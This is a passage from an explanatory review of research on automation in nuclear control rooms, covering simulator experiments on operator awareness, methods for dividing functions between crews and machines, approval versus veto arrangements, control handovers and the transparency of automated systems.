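The French utility EDF ran a similar experiment on its own simulator in 2002. Participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, and the degree of automation made no difference to their awareness, their workload or how they handled failures. But the test was weak. Jamieson and Skraaning list the participants as licensed operators in one place but say elsewhere that most were engineers. The participants also worked alone, and because they did not have to use the computerised procedures, some may have avoided the automation being tested.

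In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the crew stepped in when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the performance data, videos and interviews for moments when operators had dropped out of the loop. Experts judged that the crew was still in the loop in 127 of the episodes they considered and had probably dropped out in 17. After examining those 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. But the experiment did not include a less automated version for comparison. The operators had also never used automation that ran a whole plant, and its novelty may have kept them alert.

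A 1998 Halden study raises doubts about whether the degree of automation in realistic work can be measured. Three specialists had sorted six scenarios by how automated they were, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting with simulator records. One of their formulas added up the activity of controllers, protection devices and automatic sequences, then subtracted the operators' manual actions. Others used the time each device was active. Almost any scenario could come out as highly or hardly automated, depending on the formula. The 2002 procedure experiment avoids much of this difficulty because it compared four settings of one procedure system.

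### Which objections hold up?

Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the Halden test. The most serious is that the procedure system does not seem to have failed. Suppose it tells the crew to close a valve, and the valve sticks. Operators who no longer have to find and read each step may have more attention to spare for the valve, so more automation could well help them. If the system skipped the step, the crew would have to notice that an instruction was missing. The lumberjack effect is a prediction about failures of the automation itself, and most of the concern about human oversight is also about such failures.

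The objection to the awareness measure is partly right. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The crew at Three Mile Island knew the relief valve mattered but wrongly believed it had closed. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure by pointing out that it responded to differences between scenarios and worked well in another Halden experiment. Those results suggest that it measures something real, but they aren't evidence that it measures knowledge of the plant's current state.

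Wickens and colleagues also thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the out-of-the-loop ratings. This criticism is fair, since the ratings gave a clearer statistical result than the awareness scores. Knowing whether operators feel cut off from the plant is useful, even though people can misjudge their own performance.

Another objection is that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference. Suppose more automation slows crews by ten seconds on average, and the slowdown varies between crews with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. An experiment that tests eight crews with and without the automation would have a little under a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take 34 crews. Automation could therefore have a moderate effect on failure handling, in either direction, even though the Halden experiment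 found no significant effect.

The last objection, that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, matters less here because few people doubt that working automation helps with routine tasks. The objection does show how hard the result is to classify. In an earlier commentary, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning listed the Halden experiment in a table as showing no effect on routine performance. Their later paper described it as having no measure of routine performance. A crew handling a stuck valve with a working procedure system fits neither category well.

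Jamieson and Skraaning make a strong argument that the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes mainly from students doing simple tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested anyone else. Two of them used military personnel managing simulated drones, and the other two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Three of the four measured awareness, and none found that the degree of automation affected it. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings.

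The four expert experiments are also weak evidence against the effect. Only the one with air traffic controllers produced a figure for performance after a complete breakdown, and that figure was zero. Onnasch and her colleagues cite the pilot experiment as an example of automation that helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Their table omits the harm because it covers only breakdowns in which people had to take over the whole task. For a nuclear crew following automated advice, wrong advice may matter more than a complete breakdown.

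In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections and kept their sceptical conclusion. Their warning against applying the laboratory results directly to control rooms is sound. Their experiment does not support the stronger conclusion that the lumberjack effect has little to offer designers of complex systems, because the automation in it kept working.

### Emergency procedures on paper and on screen

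Students running nuclear procedures have shown the loss of awareness that the Halden crews did not. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, gave 20 students of nuclear engineering and related subjects three hours of training and then a simulated steam generator tube rupture. Each student handled it with three kinds of procedure:

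- paper
- the same pages on a screen, with links between procedures and to the controls
- a computer-based version that also displayed the measurements and systems needed for each step.

The experimenters froze the simulation at random moments and asked about the state of the plant. This tests knowledge of current conditions, which Wickens and colleagues had found missing at Halden. The share of correct answers about what was happening was 9 percentage points lower with the on-screen pages than with paper, and 19 points lower with the computer-based version. For questions about what would happen next, the share was 4 points lower with the on-screen pages, which was not a significant difference, and 18 points lower with the computer-based version. Students performed well with the more automated procedures and reported less mental workload.

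None of these procedures chose an action or carried one out, so awareness fell at a much lower level of automation than the one where Onnasch and her colleagues found the steepest losses. Students using paper procedures probably stayed more aware because they had to search several screens for each reading and saw other parts of the plant along the way, while the computer displayed the reading for the other students. Licensed operators might lose less awareness, because their training teaches them which other readings to look at. Qing and colleagues also chose the accident for its many procedural steps, and other events may give different results.

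In *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*, Hall, Boring and colleagues (2023) tested the three types in the IEEE standard. Type 1 only shows the procedure, Type 2 adds live plant data, and Type 3 can also operate the plant. The 27 participants, nearly all of them interns at Idaho National Laboratory, used Rancor, a simplified plant simulator that beginners can learn quickly. Each participant used one type of procedure to start up the reactor three times and to shut it down after a loss of feedwater three times.

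| Average result | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (10-point scale) | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Self-rated awareness | 5.6 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Actions taken after loss of feedwater | 54 | 39 | 34 |
| Simulated revenue during start-up | $35,000 | $124,000 | $86,000 |

Workload was significantly higher with Type 1 than with Type 2 or Type 3. Awareness did not differ significantly overall, but during start-up participants rated their awareness higher with Type 2 than with Type 3. They also reported the fewest reactor trips with Type 2 and were most likely to leave a scenario unfinished with Type 1. Hall and colleagues suggest that Type 2 may be the best compromise because it supplies information while the person still works the controls.

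That suggestion needs a better test. The analysis counted repeated trials by the same person as separate observations, which makes chance differences look more convincing than they are. The 30 start-up trials, for example, came from only ten people. A combined count of reactor trips is also a poor measure of error, because a trip is a failure during start-up but participants were supposed to shut the reactor down after losing feedwater. Participants also had only three minutes to practise each scenario.

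The awareness score has a problem too. It is calculated as

awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

and participants rate all three quantities themselves. Someone who has confidently misunderstood the plant will therefore get a high score. The method that Qing and colleagues used would expose the misunderstanding, because the experimenters could compare each answer with the simulator.

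Workload is also hard to measure. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two arrangements as Watkins and colleagues, using a simulated emergency procedure. The automation either waited for approval or went ahead unless the operator intervened. Participants responded faster to a second task when the automation did not wait, suggesting they had attention to spare. But their own ratings during the task and the variability of their heart rate both indicated a higher workload. The effects were medium-sized, mostly 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. Watching for a reason to intervene may take little visible work and still be a strain. The mixed result fits what Watkins and colleagues found, but four researchers worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent.

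### Can students stand in for operators?

The NRC has tried to find out using university students, because licensed crews are expensive and hard to recruit. In its test facility programme, the students play reactor operators in a simplified control room, and a former operator plays the supervisor. *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme's first experiments, which varied the task and the type of display. Students checked the state of an instrument, watched for changes in a reading or operated a control. Watching for changes was the hardest task and produced the highest workload, whichever display the students used. This fits Bainbridge's observation that people find it hard to keep watching a display on which little happens.

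The programme's next experiment used formerly licensed operators and a full-scope simulator, and Hughes and colleagues report that it further validated the findings from students. That supports using students to study basic control-room actions. The NRC gave students only tasks that depend on rules and practised skills, because they lack the knowledge for anything harder. Such tasks include confirming that a valve is open, but not deciding whether an automated diagnosis makes sense.

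Studies on Rancor suggest a similar limit. Students and operators have performed about equally well on it, but the operators had better situation awareness. An experiment with students may therefore predict how long a step takes more accurately than how well a crew understands the plant. Situation awareness is also the measure on which Qing's students and the Halden crews differed.

### A check from rail signalling

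Rail signallers control trains from a room of screens, and British signallers already work at several levels of automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there, on a training simulator that behaved like their own workstation. In one condition, the signallers set every train's route by hand. In another, trains followed preset routes unless the signaller changed them. In the most automated condition, a system chose routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. Each session lasted 30 minutes, and halfway through, the experimenters closed a busy station platform.

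| Average result | Manual | Preset routes | Automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure (1–9) | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure (1–9) | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Performance against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Passive watching per 15 minutes | 22 seconds | 236 seconds | 365 seconds |

As in the laboratory, signallers with more automation had less work and performed better. When the platform closed, workload rose by 1.9 points with automatic route setting and by about 1.1 points in the other two conditions. Even then, workload was lowest with the most automation. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the larger rise came from signallers having to get involved again and rebuild a picture of the traffic.

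Signallers spent about 40 per cent of their time in "passive watching", sitting back while looking at the screens, when routes were set automatically, and almost none when they worked manually. The researchers did not measure situation awareness, because rail signalling had no validated test for it. Leaning back does not prove that someone has lost track. Some signallers may have been saving effort while the railway ran normally, since they sat up and became more active when it did not.

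The signallers also knew that their automation's algorithms were unreliable during disruption, so they placed electronic reminders on the screen to stop it from sending trains towards the closed platform. They spent much more time on these reminders with automatic route setting than in the other two conditions. The reminders let them oversee the automation without checking every decision, by ruling out a set of bad ones in advance. But the experimenters had announced the closure, so the signallers did not have to discover that the automation was about to make a mistake, whereas a nuclear crew would have to discover that the automation's diagnosis was wrong.

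### What simulator experiments cannot show

The small number of crews matters most for rare errors. Suppose all eight crews in an experiment notice that a procedure system has skipped a step. If crews in general missed such errors 31 per cent of the time, eight successes in a row would still happen about once in 20 experiments:

(1 − 0.31)⁸ ≈ 0.05

The experiment therefore cannot rule out a miss rate of nearly one in three. To show with the same confidence that crews miss fewer than 1 error in 100, researchers would have to test about 300 crews and see no misses.

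Experimental sessions are also short. Balfe and colleagues point out that signallers normally work for several hours and that the effects of a disruption may grow more complicated over that time. Half an hour is too short to show any habit of not checking that builds up over months, so experiments probably underestimate over-reliance, although new users may also struggle with displays they would later find easy.

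Finally, operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, because simulator sessions usually involve faults. An automation failure can also surprise a crew only once. If each crew works at four degrees of automation and the system fails once at each, the crew will have learned to look for failures before the last three. Giving each crew only one degree of automation would preserve the surprise but require many more crews. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups takes about 64 crews in each.

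Routine training could supply numbers like these. The NRC's SACADA database records how licensed operators perform in training scenarios, so it can include results from far more crews than a single experiment. Those crews also know they are in a simulator, but an instructor could have the procedure system give one wrong instruction during a session that the crew believes is about something else.

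## Which decisions should the machine take and which the operator?

The crews in these experiments worked with a division of labour that somebody else had chosen. Engineers call this choice function allocation, which means assigning each of the plant's jobs to people, machines or the physics of the plant. A designer can compare the strengths of people and machines, compare the consequences of their mistakes, choose an intermediate level of automation, or let control shift between operator and machine as conditions change. None of these methods works for every decision in a control room.

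### Comparing abilities

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by NRC staff, reproduce the list. Lightly paraphrased, it reads:

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
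|---|---|
| Detecting very faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light and sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
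| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Under the list, the machine would trip the reactor and the crew would handle diagnosis, which is roughly how nuclear plants divide the work today.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC wanted a more systematic way to divide control functions between people and machines. Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983), in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, pointed out that machines don't necessarily do well at tasks people do badly. Both can sort objects by size at low speed, and neither is well suited to weighing many competing values. Designers should therefore rate people and machines separately for each function. If both would do badly, designers should change the function. If both would do well, designers can choose between them on other grounds, such as cost or what the workers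 prefer.

Before comparing the ratings, designers ask whether the function must be automatic, whether a machine can do it, whether a person must do it and whether a person can. They may split a function and ask the same questions about each part. Pulliam and colleagues put no numbers on the ratings, because "there is no cookie cutter" for such decisions. They wanted a panel of engineers, human factors specialists and experienced operators to make several hundred of these decisions in each round, with the team leader deciding if the panel could not agree. The method makes designers consider each function and record their reasons, but they still decide by expert judgement.

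The IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992) similarly recommends automating work that is rigidly prescribed, tedious or stressful and leaving people the work that needs pattern recognition, abstraction and planning. The operator would become a "situation manager" who deals with the unexpected. According to Dickerson and colleagues, the NRC's guidance for reviewing function allocation, last revised in 2012, still rests mainly on a literature review that accompanied the 1983 method.

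Advances in AI weaken this approach because several entries in the left-hand column are no longer unique to people. Learning systems can recognise patterns, generalise from examples and find the relevant record among millions, as document assistants in US plants already do. Dickerson and colleagues accept that machines now match or beat people at some tasks once considered uniquely human. They also report that many of the schemes they reviewed leave decisions to people because machines cannot yet develop judgement and expertise. Those schemes would lose that justification if machines became able to do so.

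A better reason to keep a person involved is that an independent check catches errors even when the machine has better judgement. Fitts's list cannot account for this because it compares people and machines one task at a time, without considering what each adds to the other.

The list also doesn't show how automating one task changes the rest of the operator's job. Pulliam and colleagues give the example of a controller that holds the water level in the pressuriser. When a small leak begins, the controller replaces the lost water from a reserve. The crew may notice nothing until an alarm sounds, and they then respond first by trying to pump in more water from the reserve, which is already empty. Pulliam and colleagues therefore wanted designers who automate a function to give operators information about it and a task that makes them use that information.

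### Comparing what mistakes cost

Ability alone cannot settle the choice if the machine misses fewer faults and the person raises fewer false alarms. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing whichever has the lower expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of each check is

*p* × *m* × *C*ₘ + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*𝒻

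Here *p* is the probability of a fault, *m* the chance of missing it, *f* the chance of acting when there is no fault, and *C*ₘ and *C*𝒻 the costs of those two errors.

Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. A machine misses 1 per cent of faults and acts falsely in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. A person misses 10 per cent of faults and acts falsely in 0.1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, of which the machine misses one and the person misses ten. The machine also acts falsely 999 times and the person about 100 times. Choosing the machine therefore prevents nine misses but adds 899 false actions, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than about 100 times as much harm as a false action.

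A reactor trip passes this test easily. A needless trip might cost a large plant a day's electricity, worth about $1.5 million at $50 a megawatt-hour. A hundred times that is $150 million, and cleaning up Three Mile Island's damaged reactor cost about $1 billion. Real protection systems should also do better than the machine in this example. With the invented failure rates used earlier, two-out-of-four voting makes both kinds of error less often than the person does, so the relative costs would not matter.

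The answer also depends on how much time the operator has, because that affects how many faults the operator misses. If a fault does its damage within seconds, the operator misses every one but also never takes a false action. The machine is then the better choice once a miss does about ten times as much harm as a false action. If the operator has an hour and misses only 2 per cent of faults, that threshold rises to about 900 times. If the fault is ten times rarer and the error rates are the original ones, the threshold rises from 100 to 1,000, because nearly all the machine's actions would be false.

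This explains why designers leave expensive, slow and hard-to-reverse actions to people. At Davis-Besse, releasing reactor water into the containment needlessly would have been expensive, and waiting a few minutes did little harm. But if the feedwater had not come back, never releasing the water could have led to the loss of the core. A crew that is free to wait therefore also needs a clear limit on how long it can wait, and its instruments must be able to show when it has reached that limit.

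The person and the machine can also share the decision. If their errors are independent, the same numbers give these results:

| Who acts | Faults missed, out of 100 | False actions, out of 99,900 chances |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 1 | 999 |
| Person alone | 10 | 100 |
| Machine, but only if the person approves | 11 | 1 |
| Either, without the other's agreement | 0.1 | 1,098 |

In this example, requiring the operator to approve the machine's action does the least harm if a miss is less than about 100 times as harmful as a false action. If a miss is more than about 110 times as harmful, letting either the machine or the operator act does the least harm. Plants use this second arrangement for the reactor trip, which either the protection system or an operator can start. Leaving the decision to the operator alone is never the least harmful choice in this example.

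People who see a machine's answer tend to agree with it, so their judgment is unlikely to be fully independent. The stronger this tendency, the closer operator approval comes to letting the machine decide alone. Designers also tend to set the machine's sensitivity as if no one checked its alerts. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) showed that the best setting for a machine working alone is not the best when a person checks its alerts. A person can filter out false alerts, which is a reason to make the machine more sensitive, but a person who sees too many false alerts may stop checking them.

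The hardest part of this method is finding the numbers. A designer has to estimate the probability of a fault that may never have occurred, and to put a core melt and a day's lost electricity on the same scale. The calculation is still useful when one option is clearly better, as it is for the reactor trip. But if the threshold is 100 and the estimated cost ratio could be anything from 20 to 500, the calculation gives no answer.

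### Does agreement on moderate automation show that it is safe?

Most researchers recommend something between manual control and full automation. Dickerson and colleagues searched three databases for work published since 1983, using 64 search terms. They skipped any search that returned more than 1,000 results and excluded research on driving, which they considered too different from running a nuclear plant. That left 8,729 items. They screened these by title, abstract and full text, then added 44 from reference lists, for a final set of 123 sources.

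Of these, 111 discussed how to keep people "in the loop", meaning aware of what the automation is doing and able to step in. They overwhelmingly favoured levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts once a person approves (level 5) or unless a person objects in time (level 6). Nearly all recommended that people keep authority over decisions, and many warned designers against automating everything they could.

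This agreement is weaker evidence of safety than it appears from the numbers, because the papers are not independent. Most of the descriptive schemes derive from either the 1978 scale or the four-stage model of 2000, so they can share the mistakes of those frameworks. The reviewers also found more than a third of the final set by following other papers' references.

About 39 per cent of the sources were purely qualitative and described ways of dividing work without using measurements to choose between them. Dickerson and colleagues counted recommendations and did not combine the sizes of measured effects, so their review cannot show how much safer a moderate level of automation is, or whether the advantage holds when the automation is wrong. The experiments with nuclear crews do not answer the second question either.

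The reactor trip is also a counterexample, because it sits at level 7, above the recommended range, and nobody proposes making the protection system wait for approval. The IAEA found in 1992 that automatic equipment protected the plant's safety limits in almost all cases. Countries differed more on how far operators could adjust or veto this equipment. Moderate automation may be good general advice for tasks where a person has time to contribute, but a designer still has to decide which tasks those are.

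### Approval or veto when the crew is overloaded

The consensus also groups approval with veto. If the operator does not respond, a machine that needs approval will not act, while one that is subject to a veto will proceed. This difference hardly matters when the crew can check every recommendation in time, but it matters a great deal when they cannot.

Take the lone operator described earlier, who receives 20 recommendations an hour and has time to check only three-quarters of them. Suppose that 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong, and that a check catches nine errors in ten and never rejects a correct recommendation. Over 20,000 recommendations, the results would be:

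| Arrangement | Wrong actions taken | Right actions not taken in time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 15 | 4,950 |
| Veto | 65 | 0 |

The veto allows 50 more wrong actions and completes 4,950 more right ones. It is therefore better unless a wrong action does more than 99 times as much harm as the absence of a right one. In general, if a fraction *w* of recommendations is wrong, the veto is better when

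harm of a wrong action / harm of a missing right action < (1 − *w*)/*w*

The formula omits the crew's workload. Workload determines how many recommendations go unchecked, and so how much is at stake, but not which arrangement is better for those recommendations.

The threshold depends on the machine's error rate, which may rise during an accident. An accident that overwhelms the crew with recommendations may also damage instruments or take the plant outside the conditions its designers considered. If 1 recommendation in 5 were wrong, the threshold would fall from 99 to 4, and a veto that worked well in routine operation could do more harm than good.

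The harm from delay varies as well. A recommendation to adjust a tank level can wait half an hour, so requiring approval does little harm. Starting a spare feedwater pump is urgent, and the crew can usually stop it again, so it makes more sense to let the machine act unless the operator vetoes it. Stopping emergency injection removes protection, and a mistake may be impossible to undo, so the machine should wait for approval even if the crew is busy. The choice between approval and veto can therefore differ for two valves in the same system.

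A veto also needs a long enough window. If the crew takes 12 minutes on average to answer and the machine waits only two, the operators have little chance to object, and the system is effectively at level 7. A longer window helps only if the plant can tolerate the wait. The crew could also be asked to approve fewer, larger decisions. For example, a crew that has confirmed which generator is leaking can approve its isolation once instead of approving each valve separately.

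### Letting control change hands

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the machine does as conditions change. All 111 papers on keeping people in the loop favor some form of it over a fixed division of work. The machine takes on more when the operator is overloaded and gives some work back when the operator has too little to do, which also preserves the operator's skill. Dickerson and colleagues describe an assembly system in which a robot takes over tasks when its human partner slows down or makes too many errors, then returns them when the person recovers.

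The system needs a trigger for changing which decisions the machine takes, and the papers disagreed about what that trigger should be. The system can respond to the operator's performance, to bodily signs such as heart rate, or to the number of tasks arriving. Designers can also use simulations to fix thresholds in advance, which makes the changes easier to predict.

Measures of the operator can contradict each other, as response times and heart rate did in the experiment by Schreck and colleagues. A trigger based on response times would have given participants more work, and one based on heart rate would have given them less. Counting tasks is simpler, but ten trivial alarms would count for more than one difficult diagnosis.

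A trigger can also switch control too often. If the machine takes over feedwater control when the operator is busy 80 per cent of the time and returns it when that figure falls below 79 per cent, control may change hands every few minutes. Returning it only below 50 per cent would prevent most of this, but the operator would be out of touch with the system's current state for longer.

Most of the papers recommend that people decide when the automation should do more, partly so that it does not surprise them. But someone who is overloaded or has not noticed a problem may not ask for help. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) argues that the machine must sometimes take control without asking, for example when a driver has not braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply.

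The car can warn the driver or brake by itself. If its situation monitoring and its monitoring of the driver fail independently, the chances of preventing the accident are

*P*(warning works) = *d* × *n* × *r*

*P*(braking works) = *d* × *n*

where *d* is the chance that the car recognises the danger, *n* the chance that it recognises the driver's failure to act, and *r* the chance that the driver responds to the warning in time. With invented values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.70, the warning prevents 65 per cent of accidents and automatic braking prevents 93 per cent. Both systems misjudge a safe road equally often, but needless braking may cause a rear-end collision, whereas a needless warning is mostly an annoyance. Waiting for more evidence would reduce these errors, but it would leave a warned driver less time to respond.

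The algebra applies to a reactor as well as to a car, and it supports automatic action when a crew cannot respond in time. But *n* may be much lower in a control room. A car can easily detect whether the driver is pressing the brake, whereas a plant computer can detect that nobody has opened a valve but not whether the crew forgot or decided to wait. If a machine at Davis-Besse had treated the supervisor's decision to wait as a lapse, it could have released radioactive water into the containment just before feedwater returned.

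People also object more to some interventions than to others. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted a car that braked when they failed to. They did not fully accept one that stopped them from changing lanes, although it prevented accidents better than a warning did. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so drivers might be less tolerant of a system that sometimes does. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest a softer block, in which the steering wheel stiffens but the driver can overcome it by pushing harder. A control room could similarly ask a second operator to confirm before anyone stops a safety pump. The British rule against switching off a working safety system in the first 30 minutes is a harder block.

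### The risk of the handover itself

Whenever control passes between AI and the crew, each may briefly treat the other as in charge. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the risk of these handovers the main test of how much to automate. (Small modular reactors produce less power than today's large plants and are meant to be built largely in factories.) Under this test, a plant should give AI a high level of control only if handovers in both directions carry an acceptable risk.

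They define five levels of automation, from manual control to a machine that decides alone, and look for handover problems at the two where control passes back and forth. At level 3 the person and the machine share control, and at level 4 the machine runs the process under constant human supervision. Mascherona and colleagues then list ways in which a handover can go wrong:

- the machine asks for help too late, or does not recognise that it needs help
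- the operator takes over without understanding the current state of the plant
- the operator starts to take over but does not finish
- the operator gives control back while the reason for taking it still exists
- the machine does not step in when the operator is incapacitated.

The paper's real example, from Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, involved no AI. A transfer of the control rods from automatic to manual control was left incomplete, and reactor power rose too high within about 40 seconds.

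For each plant, designers would find the causes of such failures, apply known good practice, add safety margins and, if required, calculate the remaining risk. British law requires them to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Mascherona and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real plant, though they suggest automated reactor start-up as a test. Their evidence that handovers are especially dangerous is also thin. One source they cite is about whether language models could seize power, rather than how control passes between machines and operators.

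The proposal is useful because it makes designers check whether the crew has enough time to take over, which they can overlook when the level of automation is fixed. Suppose an AI system controlling feedwater can keep the plant stable for four minutes after it asks for help. If the crew needs one minute to notice the request, three to work out what is happening and one to act, they will take over a minute too late, even if both the AI and the crew are very good at controlling feedwater.

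But handover risk can't be the only test. A system that never hands over control has no handover risk, so the test alone would favour complete automation. Mascherona and colleagues avoid this by assuming that nuclear plants will always keep a person involved. The test also depends on something prompting a handover. An AI system that confidently diagnoses the wrong fault may not request one, and the crew may see no reason to intervene.

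Unlike a car in traffic, a nuclear plant can also fall back on a reactor trip if the feedwater system can't be left for five minutes until the crew is ready. The trip does not require anyone to be ready. The IAEA recommended in 1992 that automation should fail gradually and that further layers of protection should keep operators from having to take over suddenly. The crew would still have to manage the plant after the trip, but they would have more time and could follow procedures they have practised.

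### A broken tube, function by function

Dickerson and colleagues use a steam generator tube rupture to show how a response can be divided among people, machines and natural physical processes. The protection system will probably trip the reactor, with the operator as its backup. The crew then isolates the damaged generator by stopping its main feedwater, closing its steam valve and drains, and sending auxiliary feedwater to the other generators. The review suggests that automation could take over these steps while the operator concentrates on decisions and natural circulation cools the core.

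The example omits the end of the response. Reactor water keeps leaking into the damaged generator as long as the reactor circuit is at the higher pressure, and the emergency injection pumps help to keep it there. The crew therefore has to cool the circuit, lower its pressure and eventually stop the injection. Applying the tests of cost, time and reversibility to the whole sequence gives one possible allocation:

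| Function | Who or what does it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the chain reaction | Machine or crew, without the other's agreement | Delay costs far more than a needless trip |
| Identify the damaged generator | Machine suggests, crew confirms | A wrong answer sacrifices a healthy generator |
| Isolate it | Machine runs the sequence after one approval | Many routine steps follow from one decision |
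| Feed the other generators | Machine starts the flow, crew can adjust it | Urgent and easy to correct |
| Carry heat out of the core | Coolant pumps, or natural circulation if they stop | Physics can do it without power |
| Cool the circuit and lower its pressure | Crew sets the target, machine controls the rate | Needs both judgement and steady control |
| Stop the injection | Crew decides, machine shows whether the conditions are met | A mistake removes protection |

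Isolating the damaged generator is the most debatable entry. If the crew is too busy to approve it, the generator may fill with water and release more radioactivity. If the machine's diagnosis is right 95 per cent of the time, then by the earlier formula a veto is better than requiring approval, unless isolating the wrong generator does more than 19 times as much harm as failing to isolate the right one. A plant with four generators can manage for a while without one of its healthy ones, and the crew can reopen its valves, so letting the machine proceed after a reasonable wait may be justified. The 95 per cent figure must also hold for accidents in which instruments have failed, because a single faulty radiation monitor could point to the wrong generator.

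The same argument does not extend to stopping the injection. In a tube rupture the crew has to stop it, while at Three Mile Island stopping it destroyed the core. The right choice depends on whether the reactor has enough water and where the leak is. A wrong diagnosis would affect both the machine's recommendation and any check that uses the same readings. The leak continues while the machine waits for approval, but the crew usually has longer to decide than it has for the trip.

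Natural circulation cools the reactor core without a decision by the operator or a machine. Water heated in the core rises, gives up its heat in the steam generators and sinks. The IAEA recommended using such effects first and dividing only the remaining work between people and machines. But circulation requires enough water in the reactor circuit and a steam generator that can remove the heat, so the crew or a machine has to monitor the temperatures. Dickerson and colleagues warn that passive cooling depends on earlier human work. A valve left in the wrong position during maintenance can stop the flow, and operators may not find out until they need the cooling.

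## Which designs help operators check the automation?

Operators can correct a machine only if they can see that it has made a mistake. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) summarises NRC-sponsored principles for helping them see this. Displays should show the automation's goals, progress, reasoning and difficulties. They should also help operators tell whether a fault lies in the automation or in the plant. These aims are sensible, but researchers have tested few such designs with nuclear crews, and some of the results were disappointing.

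### Two opposite meanings of transparency

In control room research, automation is transparent if operators can see into it and understand what it is doing. Engineers who design remote-controlled robots or computer networks often use the word to mean the opposite, that a system works so smoothly that users look through it and forget it is there. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, call these "seeing-into" and "seeing-through" transparency, and warn that designers can choose the wrong one.

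Boeing chose the second for a flight-control function on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward and higher, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply and risk a stall. Boeing wanted the new model to fly like the old one, partly because retraining pilots is expensive, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

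The cockpit gave pilots no sign that MCAS was acting. Boeing left it out of the training for the new model, and the crew manual did not mention it. Emails between the developers and the US regulator include requests to remove it from both. Minutes of a Boeing meeting record a warning that if the company emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

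In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensors made MCAS push down the noses of two airliners, and both crashed, killing 346 people. Pilots could counter MCAS by adjusting the stabiliser themselves, but by some accounts Boeing explained MCAS to them only after the first crash. The second crash suggests that a written explanation was not enough for a crew dealing with several misleading warnings at once.

Skraaning (2024) points out in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* that MCAS did what its designers intended with the information it received. A test of the software alone could therefore have missed the problem. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that the hidden design might have been safe if MCAS had required several sensors to agree.

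Hidden automation can work well when its users never have to diagnose it or take over from it. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, corrects a loss of grip without telling the driver how, and saves thousands of lives a year. But the pressuriser's level controller can hide a leak that the crew needs to know about.

### What happened when Halden crews could see the automation

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reported three experiments with licensed crews on full-scope simulators. The first two made the automation of individual components visible. It was of five kinds, which Jamieson and Skraaning define elsewhere:

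- interlocks, which block an action that would be unsafe in the current conditions
- controllers, which regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure
- limitations, which keep values within their operating range
- protections, which keep them within safety limits
- programs, which switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

An ordinary display might show only that a pump has not started. A transparent display could also show that an interlock is blocking the pump because its supply tank is nearly empty. The operator can then check the tank instead of looking for a fault in the pump.

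Crews performed better with the transparent displays in both experiments. The improvement included faster responses, according to van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's (2022) review of the field, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*.

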